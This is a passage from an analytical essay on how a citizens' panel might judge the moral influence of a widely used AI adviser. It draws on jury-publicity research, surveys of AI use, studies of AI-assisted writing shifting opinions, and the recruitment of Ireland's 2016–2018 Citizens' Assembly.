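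Kistler (2024) proposes that whether the American constitution requires judges to ask potential jurors what they have heard about a case, and not just whether they can be fair, should depend on how extensive the publicity was and how much it harmed the defendant. Panel organisers could likewise ask candidates which questions they had put to the adviser and what answers they got. Candidates who agreed to share their chat histories could answer from those, relying less on memory or self-knowledge.

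Screening by opinion is more dangerous on a moral panel than on a jury. A juror is supposed to arrive without a view on whether Irvin killed anyone, so removing people with fixed opinions brings the jury closer to the ideal. But adults normally have views about what they owe their parents. If organisers removed everyone who agreed with the adviser, they would remove 68 per cent of the country and almost guarantee a verdict against the adviser.

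In Irvin's case, the court screened out 103 people, nearly a quarter of the panel, because they objected to the death penalty on grounds of conscience. The people who remained were more willing than their neighbours to see someone executed.

### Warnings from the judge

Judges commonly tell jurors to ignore anything they heard outside court. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, tested such instructions on 617 adults from jury rolls and 14 students. The instructions did not reduce the effect of either factual publicity, which gave incriminating information about the defendant, or emotional publicity, which was likely to make people angry or upset.

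Educating jurors has done no better so far. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022) tested a video that the federal court for western Washington made to teach jurors about unconscious bias. Researchers randomly assigned 330 undergraduates to read either publicity about a murder case or unrelated articles. About nine days later, some of them watched the video before seeing the trial. Those who had read the publicity were more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the difference. The video covered bias in general, though, and the researchers suggest that a remedy designed for publicity might work better.

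Diamond's *Jury: Behavioral Aspects* gives a reason to expect that a specific correction would be more effective. Judges traditionally avoid mentioning things that jurors should ignore. If jurors in a death penalty case wrongly believe that a murderer who escapes execution will soon be free, a judge who doesn't mention parole leaves that belief uncorrected.

So a warning that "AI may have influenced your views" would probably achieve little on a panel. Organisers could instead list the adviser's most common claims about ageing parents, with the evidence for and against each. This should work best for factual errors, such as a wrong figure for how many carers become ill. It would help less with the adviser's moral claim, because there is no agreed answer to check it against.

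### Waiting

Courts can also postpone a trial (a continuance). Kramer and colleagues found that a delay of several days between the publicity and the trial was an effective remedy for factual publicity but not for emotional publicity. A washout period might have the same limit. A panel member could forget what the adviser told her about the cost of care homes but still feel the resentment towards her mother that it helped her put into words.

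The result needs more support. If the emotional articles had a stronger effect to begin with, more of it would remain after the same delay, even if both effects faded at the same rate. *Methodological considerations in pretrial publicity research* describes an experiment in which factual and emotional publicity of about equal strength both biased people, with no significant difference between them. The experiment did not test whether one effect faded faster than the other.

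Other evidence on whether delay helps is discouraging or inconclusive. The Jury Expert (2014) cites a 1986 experiment by Davis in which waiting a week made no difference. The experiment used only 20 mock juries, divided among four conditions, so it could have missed any benefit that wasn't very large. In *Trial by Tabloid*, publicity still had an effect after about nine days.

Steblay and colleagues even found larger effects after longer delays. It seems unlikely that waiting itself made people more biased. Studies with long delays may have used real cases with heavier coverage, in which people kept hearing about the defendant while they waited.

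None of these experiments provides much evidence about a washout of several months, which the earlier calculation suggested a panel might need. Bruschke could be right that publicity has mostly faded by the time of a real trial. To test this, researchers would have to expose people to publicity and bring them back a year later. Courts have another reason not to wait so long, because witnesses also forget things, as the Constitutional Rights Foundation's *Is a Fair Trial Possible in the Age of Mass Media?* points out.

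### Talking it over

Kramer and colleagues found that deliberating strengthened the effect of pretrial publicity on jurors, although judges often hope that jurors will correct one another's biases.

A difference between individual jurors can become a larger difference between juries. Devine and colleagues report that in real trials, the verdict most jurors preferred on the first ballot became the final verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. In a hypothetical case, 42 per cent of people who never saw the publicity would vote to convict after hearing the evidence, compared with 58 per cent of people who did. If twelve jurors decide independently, at least seven will initially favour conviction on about 20 per cent of the unexposed juries and 61 per cent of the exposed ones, a gap of 41 points compared with 16 between individuals.

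Experiments don't always show such a large effect. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* summarises a 2020 study by Ruva and Coy, in which 495 people formed 96 mock juries to consider the case of a babysitter accused of murdering a nine-month-old boy. According to the University of South Florida, juries whose members had all read stories critical of the prosecution acquitted her every time. Juries whose members had all read stories against her convicted only 38 per cent of the time, and jurors who had read those stories did not differ from jurors who had read no publicity.

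The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt may explain some of this asymmetry, because it gives jurors who favour acquittal an advantage in discussion. A moral panel would have no such rule unless its organisers wrote one. They could, for instance, require a two-thirds majority to declare a change harmful, but this would protect whichever view they chose as the default.

Mixing members exposed to different influences may reduce bias more than relying on discussion alone. A 2017 experiment that Palo Alto University summarises found that bias could spread during deliberation to jurors who had not seen the publicity, but that juries could be less biased if their members had seen publicity with opposite slants. A panel could similarly include users of several AI advisers, whose biases might offset each other. This would help only if the advisers pushed people in different directions, and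 the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested changed opinions in similar ways.

### Moving the trial

Moving a trial to another place is probably the most effective remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to overcome what they have heard. It is also expensive, and American judges seldom do it. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it* reports that they seldom do it even in death penalty cases, where coverage tends to be highly negative. The trial also has to move far enough to get away from the coverage, and Irvin's went to a county that received the same newspapers.

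Qualls notes in *The answer to trial publicity is a better question* that courts developed remedies like this when news was mostly local and temporary. Coverage now stays online and can reach people anywhere. When O.J. Simpson stood trial, people in every American town had heard the story. But few people far from a crime follow an ordinary murder case, so a court can usually find a place where people know little about it.

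A panel judging the effects of a national AI adviser can't be drawn from a distant, unexposed town, as a jury might be. People in every town use the adviser, and many of those who don't are exposed to it indirectly. Members from abroad might understand the country's families less well and have AI advisers of their own.

The lack of an unaffected town also makes the influence harder to measure. Publicity researchers can create an unexposed group by using an invented or obscure murder case, but nobody can find adults who have never come across the question of what children owe their parents.

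Irvin's lawyers could also show the Supreme Court what people in Gibson County had read. They attached 46 exhibits to one motion, so the justices could judge how hostile the coverage was. An AI adviser's influence, however, is spread across millions of private conversations, and each user may hear something slightly different. The company that runs the adviser may have records of these conversations, but the panel's organisers would need its cooperation and the users' consent to examine even a sample.

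Jurors in Gibson County at least knew that they had read about Irvin, and knew what the newspapers had claimed. Someone who has used an AI adviser for five years may not remember where her view of family duty came from. She may have held it already, reached it after a bad winter with her father, or taken it from a conversation with the adviser that she has forgotten. Even if she sincerely wanted to set aside the adviser's influence, she wouldn't know which of her beliefs it had shaped.

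## People who do not use AI, and how it reaches them anyway

If a country has a national AI adviser, organisers won't find an unexposed town, but they could look for people who have never used an AI adviser, since every town still has some. The strictest rule would disqualify anyone with direct exposure to AI.

### How many people have never used a chatbot

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026, a third more than the 900 million that CTV News gave for late February. Most of the world's eight billion people still don't use OpenAI's products in a given week, but many of them are children, have no internet connection or use another company's chatbot.

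The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 61 per cent of people in these countries had used a system such as ChatGPT at least once, up from 40 per cent a year earlier, so at most 39 per cent could have passed the strict rule in 2025.

The American figures are newer and more detailed, but inconsistent. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 51 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2026 never use a chatbot. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) puts the share at only a third, based on a poll in May. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports that, in April, 31 per cent said they never use AI tools and another 6 per cent weren't sure.

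| Group of American adults | Never use a chatbot (Gottfried and colleagues) | Never use AI tools (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 31% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 34% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 77% | 41% |
| No college degree | Not given | 36% |
| College degree | Not given | 21% |

The surveys disagree partly because their questions differ, since "AI tools" covers more than chatbots, and probably also because different kinds of people answer them. YouGov questions people who have signed up to take surveys online, and a 70-year-old who does that is presumably more at ease with computers than most people her age.

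The surveys do agree that non-users are older and poorer than other people, and that fewer of them have degrees. A longer report on the Pew survey, *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, puts chatbot use at 41 per cent among people with lower incomes and 66 per cent among those with upper incomes. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that in November 2025 about half of people with a high school education or less used AI in their personal lives, compared with 78 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. Chatbot use barely differs by political party (49 per cent of Republicans and 50 per cent of Democrats), so organisers could at least balance a panel of non-users politically.

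Religious Americans appear to be more open to AI than other Americans. Baptist Standard's *Barna Research suggests more Christians are adopting AI* reports that 44 per cent of practising Christians in the US often use AI in their personal lives, compared with 31 per cent of all adults. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two studies and found that more religious people were more open to taking moral advice from a chatbot, seemingly mainly because they look for moral advice from many sources, including friends and family. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the result may not hold for believers who spend little time online. If it does, a rule against AI users would tend to remove people who habitually ask others what is right and keep people who rely on themselves.

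The pool of people who do not use AI is also shrinking. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) shows chatbot use rising from 33 per cent of adults in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, though the wording of the question changed in between. Among people aged 65 and over, it nearly doubled, from 12 to 23 per cent. The share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026).

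Some of the remaining non-users may hold out for a while. Two thirds of non-users, or about 34 per cent of all adults, told Pew that they were unlikely to start within a year. When Pew asked non-users for their reasons, 83 per cent said they weren't interested, 79 per cent worried about their personal information and 76 per cent didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Someone who distrusts chatbots may think worse of a moral change if she hears that a chatbot helped to cause it.

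### How far a panel of non-users would miss

If non-users think differently from everyone else, a panel made up only of non-users will misjudge what the whole population thinks. Let p be the share of non-users, N their average view on some scale and U the average view of users. The population's average is then pN + (1 − p)U. A panel of non-users will come out near N, so its error is

N − [pN + (1 − p)U] = (1 − p)(N − U).

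If non-users are 30 per cent of the population and the two groups differ on average by half a standard deviation, using only non-users to estimate the population's average gives an error of 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35 standard deviations. Recruiting more non-users does not reduce this error, because every new member comes from the same group. A panel of 100 people chosen at random from the whole population would typically miss by about 0.1 (one divided by the square root of 100), and a random panel of eight would do about as well as even a very large panel of non-users.

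In the example of the family adviser, 68 per cent of the country shares the adviser's view. With a difference of half a standard deviation, about 75 per cent of users would share it, compared with 52 per cent of non-users, so the panel would split almost evenly.

The error also grows as AI spreads. If only 10 per cent of people were non-users and the difference between the groups stayed the same, the error would be 0.45. The difference would probably grow too, because the last people still avoiding a technology are likely to be more unusual than those who started late.

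But a panel that agreed with the present public would be no use as a check on AI influence. The groups may differ because non-users already held stricter views about family before AI advisers existed, or because the adviser changed its users' views. Only the earlier difference is a flaw in the panel. Suppose it accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 standard deviations. The panel would then be 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, standard deviations away from the view that an uninfluenced public would have held. The remaining 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, is the influence that the organisers wanted to exclude.

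A poll taken today can't separate the two causes. Researchers might be able to separate them by returning to people who answered survey questions about ageing parents before chatbots became popular in late 2022, and asking whether they now use AI. If the people who later avoided chatbots were already stricter in 2020, AI can't have caused that part of the difference. But few older surveys will have asked exactly the right question, and the two groups' views could have diverged since 2020 for reasons other than AI.

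Organisers could also shrink the error by disqualifying fewer people. According to YouGov, 25 per cent of Americans have asked an AI for advice on a personal matter and 69 per cent have not. Excluding only those who have asked would raise p to about 0.69, and the error would fall to about 0.16 if the groups still differed by half a standard deviation. The panel would include people who use AI for recipes and spreadsheets, and some of them would have picked up views from it on other things. But a rule that excludes a quarter of the country is easier to defend to the public than one that excludes half.

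### What weighting corrects

Pollsters deal with unbalanced samples by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If a fifth of adults are under 30, a panel of 100 non-users that matched the Pew figures would have about 13 members under 30 instead of 20 members. Organisers could count each of their answers about one and a half times.

Weighting the panel by age removes the error only if young non-users think like other young people. About two thirds of American adults under 30 use chatbots, so a 25-year-old who never has is unusual. She may distrust technology companies, or have a close family she would rather talk to. Weighting would give her answers more influence as representative of her age group, even though whatever kept her away from chatbots might also have shaped her view of what children owe their parents.

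Weighting can therefore correct only for traits measured in both the panel and the population. If age, education and income explain 0.2 of the 0.5-standard-deviation difference between users and non-users, good weights will remove that part. The remaining 0.3 still leaves an error of 0.21, about twice the sampling error of a random panel of 100.

The two American surveys show how large a difference can remain after weighting. YouGov weights its results by gender, age, race, education, region, voting history and party. It found that 41 per cent of people aged 65 and over never use AI tools, while Pew found that 77 per cent never use a chatbot. The different questions may explain some of this gap. But if the older people on YouGov's panel are more comfortable with technology than others their age, weighting by age will not correct for that.

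Organisers could measure more traits, such as how often people see their parents, how much they trust companies and how early they buy new gadgets. But they would need another survey to measure the same traits across the whole country, and they would never know whether they had included every relevant trait.

### Communities that limit technology

Some communities avoid AI because they have agreed to limit technology in general. The best known are the Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States. Each church district has its own rules, which the Amish call the *Ordnung*. Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt explain in *The Amish* (2013) that the Amish judge a device by what it would do to the family and the church, and don't consider technology evil in itself. The Amish adopt some technologies, refuse others and change many to suit themselves.

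Most Amish districts refuse television, car ownership and electricity from the public grid. Many members still ride in a neighbour's car, run workshop tools on compressed air, charge batteries, and use a telephone that several families keep in a shed away from their houses. Some districts let business owners have mobile phones or computers with limited functions. A carpenter may sell furniture through an outsider's website, and the outsider may write the descriptions with AI.

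The Amish seem attractive as panel members because avoiding AI is normal among them. An Amish man who has never used a chatbot may be quite ordinary in his community, whereas a software engineer who never had would be very odd among her peers. And since the community adopted its rules long before chatbots existed, its members are not a group self-selected for disliking AI.

An Amish panel could not represent anyone else. The Amish share a faith, usually leave school at about 14, and live in large families near their relatives. Older couples often retire to a small house next to one of their children. The United States exempts the Amish from Social Security, the federal pension scheme, because they regard looking after the old as a duty of the family and the church. An Amish panel would almost certainly reject the adviser's view of what children owe their parents, and would have done so fifty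 years ago, so organisers could not learn from its verdict whether AI had distorted everyone else's judgement.

The selection formula gives the same answer. Fewer than one American adult in a thousand is Amish, so 1 − p is nearly 1 and the error is almost the whole difference between the Amish and other people. Weighting can't correct this, because no Amish members can represent secular people who live in apartments in Chicago.

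People who do not use AI might not want to serve on a panel. The Amish try to stay separate from the wider society, and many avoid serving on juries because they don't think it is their place to judge others. Strictly Orthodox Jewish communities that use "kosher" phones, which block the internet, also raise difficulties, since their members share religious teaching on the questions a panel would consider.

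Communities like the Amish could be more useful for studying change. If Amish opinion about family duty stayed the same over five years while opinion elsewhere changed, whatever changed it probably didn't reach the Amish. The cause could be an AI adviser, but it could also be television, house prices or many other things that affect the Amish less.

### AI text that reaches people who never ask for it

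Many people who don't use chatbots still read AI text. Pew Research Center found that 60 per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, 30 per cent don't, and 10 per cent aren't sure. Only 49 per cent use chatbots, so at least 11 per cent of adults, more than a fifth of non-users, read the summaries but don't use chatbots. At most 40 per cent of adults do neither, counting everyone who isn't sure as not reading the summaries. Among people under 30, the figure is at most 27 per cent.

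A person has had direct exposure if she knows that she is reading an AI summary, even if she has never opened a chatbot, and ambient exposure if she doesn't realise it. The text may be identical in both cases, so the distinction is about what she could tell an organiser rather than how much the text influenced her.

News is harder to avoid. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detection program on about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9 per cent as partly or wholly written by AI. When the researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, they found a disclosure of AI use in only five. Opinion pieces matter more to a moral panel than weather reports do, and in three leading national newspapers they were about six times as likely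 as news articles to contain AI text. Detection programs make mistakes, and their results don't show whether a columnist took her argument from a chatbot or only used it to tidy up her sentences.

Journalists also work from material that other people have written with AI, so a reporter who has never used a chatbot may still quote AI-written text from a press release. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by late 2024 AI had produced or heavily altered as much as 24 per cent of the text in corporate press releases and about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases.

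AI may also reach non-users through messages from friends. YouGov found that 16 per cent of Americans use AI to help them write at least once a week. If a non-user regularly hears from ten people, and they are typical Americans, the chance that at least one of them uses AI this way is about 83 per cent (1 − 0.84¹⁰). Her friends may well avoid AI as she does, which would lower the figure. But one close contact, such as a daughter who writes every day with AI help, could matter more than nine acquaintances who write without it.

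Some people also use AI to answer the surveys that organisers would rely on to measure public opinion and find non-users. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked people on Prolific whether they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and about a third said that they had. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that takes surveys by itself. It passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Such a program could answer as someone who has never used a computer, so organisers who want real non-users would do better to recruit by post or on the doorstep.

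### Changes in vocabulary

The clearest sign that AI affects how people talk is the spread of words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve". In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 280,000 talks on the YouTube channels of academic institutions and found that speakers began to use these words more often after ChatGPT came out.

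Some of those speakers may have been reading from a script that a chatbot had helped to write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, avoided this problem by studying 22 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words that chatbots favour became moderately more common after 2022, while synonyms that chatbots don't favour showed no consistent change. This difference makes a general change in topics or formality a less likely explanation. But some of the favoured words may already have been getting more common, and chatbots may have picked up a trend that people started.

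Neither study followed individual speakers or separated AI users from non-users. People who give academic talks and host technology podcasts are probably heavy users of AI, so most of what the researchers measured could come from direct exposure. To show that the words pass from person to person, researchers would have to find them spreading among people who don't use chatbots.

The studies also don't measure values, and a person can start saying "delve" without changing any moral view. Some phrases do express a moral view, such as "you don't owe them that." Researchers could look for such phrases by comparing how often chatbots and people use them, then track them in recorded conversation. But people might repeat a phrase because it is handy or to make fun of it, so researchers would also have to ask the speakers what they believe.

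### Changes in opinion

Better evidence about opinions comes from experiments with writing assistants that suggest the next few words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an assistant set up to favour one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

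In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,582 people and a wider range of topics, including the death penalty. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

The death penalty is a moral question, so these experiments bear more directly on values than the vocabulary studies do. They also involve a kind of AI that people easily forget. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence in her email program has used AI, but she may honestly tell a survey that she never uses chatbots. Like the experiments on chatbot conversations, though, these measured people who used the AI themselves. The researchers had also set the assistant to take a side, so an ordinary writing aid might have a much weaker slant.

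The people in the first experiment wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's view. If millions of people did the same, a non-user reading their posts would see what looked like a change in public opinion and might go along with it. Each step is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured whether AI changes the moral views of people who never use it.

Researchers could measure ambient exposure to AI by adapting an experiment on voting. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) describes how canvassers visited households with two registered voters and encouraged whoever opened the door either to vote or, in the comparison group, to recycle. The encouragement to vote made that person more likely to vote, and about 60 per cent of the effect passed to the other person in the house, whom the canvasser had never met. Researchers could repeat this with couples, giving one randomly chosen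 partner an AI adviser that discusses family duty and the other partner nothing. Changes in the second partner's views would directly measure ambient exposure.

People may pass on a moral view less readily than a plan to go and vote, which couples often do together. But if 60 per cent of an adviser's effect reached non-users, comparing them with users would detect only the other 40 per cent. An adviser that moved its users by 0.5 standard deviations would appear to have moved them by only 0.2. Organisers might conclude that the adviser was almost harmless when it had influenced nearly everyone.

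### Asking people whether they use AI

The simplest way to find non-users is to ask people whether they use AI, but they can report only the AI they recognised. Studies of voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors, have shown that jurors are poor judges of their own bias. Asking about AI use looks easier than asking about bias, because it concerns what people have done, not how it affected them.

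People also mean different things by "AI". When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology they first think of as AI, about three in ten named chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Nearly four in ten said they interact with AI at least several times a day, although only 16 per cent use a chatbot that often. Some people evidently count search engines, phones or smart speakers as AI and others may not, so two candidates with the same habits could give opposite answers when an organiser asks whether they use AI.

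People also cannot reliably spot AI text. In a YouGov survey, only 25 per cent of Americans thought they could always or usually tell it from human writing, and they were estimating their own ability. A candidate who says she has never read anything by an AI may therefore have read AI text that was not labelled.

An organiser could ask more specific questions, such as whether a candidate reads the AI summary at the top of a search page, accepts suggested replies on her phone, or has a relative who looks things up for her. With permission, the organiser could also check her phone's settings and search history. The candidate could keep a diary for a week of everything she reads and everyone she talks to about family matters. These checks would reveal a good deal of exposure to AI, and hardly any candidates would turn out to have none.

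Recording how much exposure each person has had would therefore make more sense than sorting people into users and non-users. Suppose that 75 per cent of daily users approve of the new attitude to parents, compared with 65 per cent of occasional users and 55 per cent of people who meet AI text only in searches and the news. This trend would suggest that approval is lower still among people with no exposure. But the same pattern would appear if traditional families used less AI, and the prediction would be hard to test because almost everyone has had some exposure.

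## Citizens' assemblies: who selects and briefs the members

Hardly anyone has escaped AI influence altogether, so organisers may do better to draw a panel from the whole population and keep AI away from it only while it works. Citizens' assemblies already recruit this way. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar forums worldwide.

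Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 comes closest to what a moral panel would do. Its first topic was abortion, which had divided the country for decades, and the public voted on the issue about a year after the assembly did. A referendum in 1983 had added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). The amendment created Article 40.3.3°, which recognised the right to life of the unborn, "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother".

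### Choosing 99 citizens

Sortition means choosing people by lot. A simple lottery for 99 seats could pick 60 women, or only five people under 25. Stratified sortition prevents this by setting quotas, so that the members match the population on a few traits such as age, sex and region.

The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, asked for 99 citizens and a chair. The government appointed Mary Laffoy, a judge, as chair in July 2016, and the market research company RED C recruited the citizens. A note on method from the Citizens' Assembly lists the quotas, which included 51 women and 48 men, 10 people aged 18 to 24, 28 people from Dublin and 6 farmers. RED C took every nth electoral district from a census list and sent an interviewer to a random address in each. From there, the interviewer called at every nth house and chose one person in the household at random.

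RED C turned away journalists, market researchers, members of the national parliament and anyone who campaigned on the assembly's topics. It accepted people who merely had an opinion on abortion. A panel on family duty could likewise exclude employees of the company that runs the adviser but accept people who agree with the adviser.

The quotas did not cover religion or views on abortion. They did cover sex, but this made little difference. politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018) cites an exit poll in which 72 per cent of women and 66 per cent of men said they had voted for repeal. At those rates, an assembly of 60 women and 39 men would have been only about half a percentage point more favourable to repeal than one that met the quota. On a panel about what grown children owe their parents, a quota for people who have looked after a parent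 would probably matter more than a quota for sex.

Quotas also can't correct for who agrees to take part. Suppose half the population enjoys civic work and one in ten of them accepts an invitation, compared with one in fifty of the other half. The civic-minded half will fill five sixths of the seats, even if the organisers meet every quota for age, sex and region. The Irish assembly paid for travel, hotels and childcare but offered no fee, and it conceded in its note on method that this might produce members with a stronger civic interest than average.

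British assemblies have tried to reduce the problem by paying people. According to the final report of the Citizens' Assembly (2018), a 2017 assembly on Brexit gave each member £200 a weekend. Laffoy saw a risk that some people would come only for the money, and left the decision to parliament. A panel that isolates people for a month would almost certainly have to pay them, because most people can't go without a month's wages.

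Members also dropped out. Over 18 months, 152 people served in the 99 seats, and Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records that 20 people who first agreed to serve never came to a meeting. Attendance at the abortion weekends rose from 76 at the first to 92 at the last, so at least 16 people at the last one had missed the first. They could read the papers and watch the recordings, but they had not attended all the same hearings as the others. A panel housed in a hotel would have less trouble with attendance but might find it harder to replace anyone who left, since a newcomer would not have been isolated beforehand.

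### Who chose the evidence

The Citizens' Assembly (2017) held hearings on abortion over four weekends between November 2016 and March 2017, and voted on a fifth weekend in April. Laffoy described the process in a speech to a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). In about 80 hours, members heard 25 experts, representatives of 17 campaigning and other groups, and recordings of six women affected by the amendment.

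Laffoy chose the speakers, with help from an expert advisory group. She looked for experts who could present the relevant facts impartially, so that members would not have to wonder whether a speaker had an agenda. She made an exception for ethics, on which members heard an overview of ethical reasoning and then both pro-life and pro-choice arguments about the moral status of the foetus and women's control over reproduction.

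A moral panel would need this exception for much of its work. An impartial expert can tell members how often carers fall ill, but it is hard to imagine an impartial expert on whether a daughter should give up her job to become a carer. Organisers would have to invite people who disagree and decide which positions deserve a speaker. The abortion debate had two organised sides, but views on family duty don't divide so neatly. One person may think that children owe care out of gratitude, another that God requires it, and a third that it depends on how the parent behaved.

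Members had some control over the briefing. The hearings in January and February included evidence on subjects they had asked about, such as rape, fatal foetal abnormalities and Irish women who travelled to Britain for abortions. Letting members request evidence helps catch what a chair overlooks, but it is less useful against an influence that members share, because people who have used the same adviser for five years may all fail to ask about the same subject.

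The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. At two minutes each, a member would have needed over 430 hours to read them all, more than five times as long as the assembly spent on the topic. The staff published the submissions online, drew a random sample for members to discuss, and pointed out the ones that told personal stories. Random sampling kept the staff from picking their favourites, but the sample would still have reflected whoever wrote in most often. Today a campaign could use AI to write thousands of different letters, so the organisers of a quarantined panel might do better to invite submissions from people chosen by lot.

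Laffoy picked the 17 groups based on whether their submissions addressed the amendment and added anything new, and on whether the two sides were balanced. She told the committee she regretted having to disappoint others. Most of the six women had written to the assembly, and the organisers asked an outside group to help find someone for one situation the letters had not adequately covered.

Opponents could examine many of these choices because the assembly published its papers and broadcast its public sessions live. A quarantined panel could be almost as open, because broadcasting its hearings would not expose members to anything as long as the public's reactions did not reach them.

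### The votes and the referendum

Laffoy drafted the ballot papers with her advisers, using suggestions from members. Members accepted the first two papers as drafted and changed the later ones before voting on them. They voted in secret, and a former returning officer supervised the count. The Citizens' Assembly (2017) published these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should Article 40.3.3° stay in full? | 79 against, 12 for |
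| Should the constitution replace or amend it, instead of just deleting it? | 50 for, 39 against |
| Should the new text explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion? | 51 for, 38 against |
| Should abortion without restriction as to reasons be lawful? | 64 per cent for |

*Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (Oireachtas, 2017) records that a parliamentary committee then also concluded that the article should be removed. In the referendum of May 2018, 66 per cent voted to remove it and let parliament legislate.

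The public's 66 per cent and the assembly's 64 per cent, which people often compare, come from votes on different questions. The assembly's vote on letting parliament legislate was closer in wording to the public vote, and only 57 per cent supported it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because members on the losing side did not necessarily want to keep the ban. With about 90 people voting, each of the assembly's percentages also has a margin of error of about ten points, before allowing for any bias in who agreed to serve. The assembly and the public clearly leaned the same way, but the closeness of the 64 and 66 per cent figures is partly luck.

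The votes on time limits are more informative. Of the members who supported abortion without restriction, 48 per cent would have allowed it up to 12 weeks, 44 per cent up to 22 weeks and 8 per cent at any stage. So about 36 per cent of all members who voted opposed abortion without restriction, 31 per cent accepted it up to 12 weeks and 33 per cent wanted a later limit or none. The member in the middle would have chosen 12 weeks, the limit parliament later adopted.

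Agreement with the public doesn't show that the assembly was right about abortion, or that it led public opinion. *The 2018 abortion referendum* (Reidy, 2020) finds that Irish attitudes had become much more liberal over the previous decade and that the campaign changed few people's views. Members' views had probably shifted somewhat too before they joined the assembly. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) finds that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support repeal. Knowing about it may have persuaded them, but people who follow politics closely may also have been more liberal to begin with.

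### The recruiter who asked friends and family

In early 2018 the assembly's staff made a random check of how RED C had recruited the newest members. Thirteen people had joined over the winter to replace members who had left. One recruiter had found seven of them through friends and family and approached them by telephone, although the rules allowed only door-to-door recruitment (Citizens' Assembly, 2018).

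The seven had attended one meeting, in January 2018, on how Ireland should run referendums. Press reports described them as seven of the 99 members at that meeting, but the assembly's final report gives an attendance of 87. The assembly removed them and said it could no longer determine the majority view on four ballot questions. In one, 52 per cent had voted in favour, and in another, 51 per cent. If everyone present voted, those were leads of two or three votes, so seven votes could have decided the result.

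RED C "apologised unreservedly", according to the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process* (2018), and RTÉ (2018) reported that it had suspended the recruiter. The company also audited its earlier recruitment and called the case an isolated incident. Laffoy published the audit and accepted its conclusion.

The abortion votes had taken place nine months before the seven joined, yet the case still damaged trust in the votes. Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018) reports that the Pro Life Campaign said it put a "question mark" over whether the government should hold the referendum at all. TheJournal.ie's *Dáil descends into row over Citizens' Assembly recruitment criticism* describes a shouting match in the lower house of parliament. The vote counts gave little reason for concern, since the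 narrowest of the main abortion votes was 50 to 39, and the same side would have won by 43 to 39 without seven of its votes. But the public had to trust that only one recruiter had been careless, and the company that had employed that recruiter did the checking.

RED C already had a safeguard against this. In its 2016 follow-up calls, it asked new members how it had first approached them, and its script required the caller to end the interview if the answer was by telephone or email. In the winter of 2017, either nobody asked the seven this question, they answered incorrectly, or somebody ignored their answers.

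Random checks are good at catching a recruiter who breaks the rules repeatedly. If the staff had checked just three of the 13 new members, they would have had about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one of the seven. A single planted member is harder to find, since checking ten people out of 99 would reveal her only about a tenth of the time. She has only one vote but may persuade others, and a company whose product the panel is judging has a strong motive to plant her. Organisers could reduce the opportunity by drawing names from a public register in front of witnesses and having an independent body check that the people who arrive are the ones who were drawn.

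Wall (2018), in *Missing Links*, sees the case as a result of relying on volunteers who receive very little money. Recruiters have to keep finding people who will give up their weekends, and those who distrust politics are the most likely to refuse. The recruiter also had to find replacements over Christmas, which probably made the job harder. A panel that asks for a month of isolation would put its recruiters under even more pressure.

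### France's convention on the end of life

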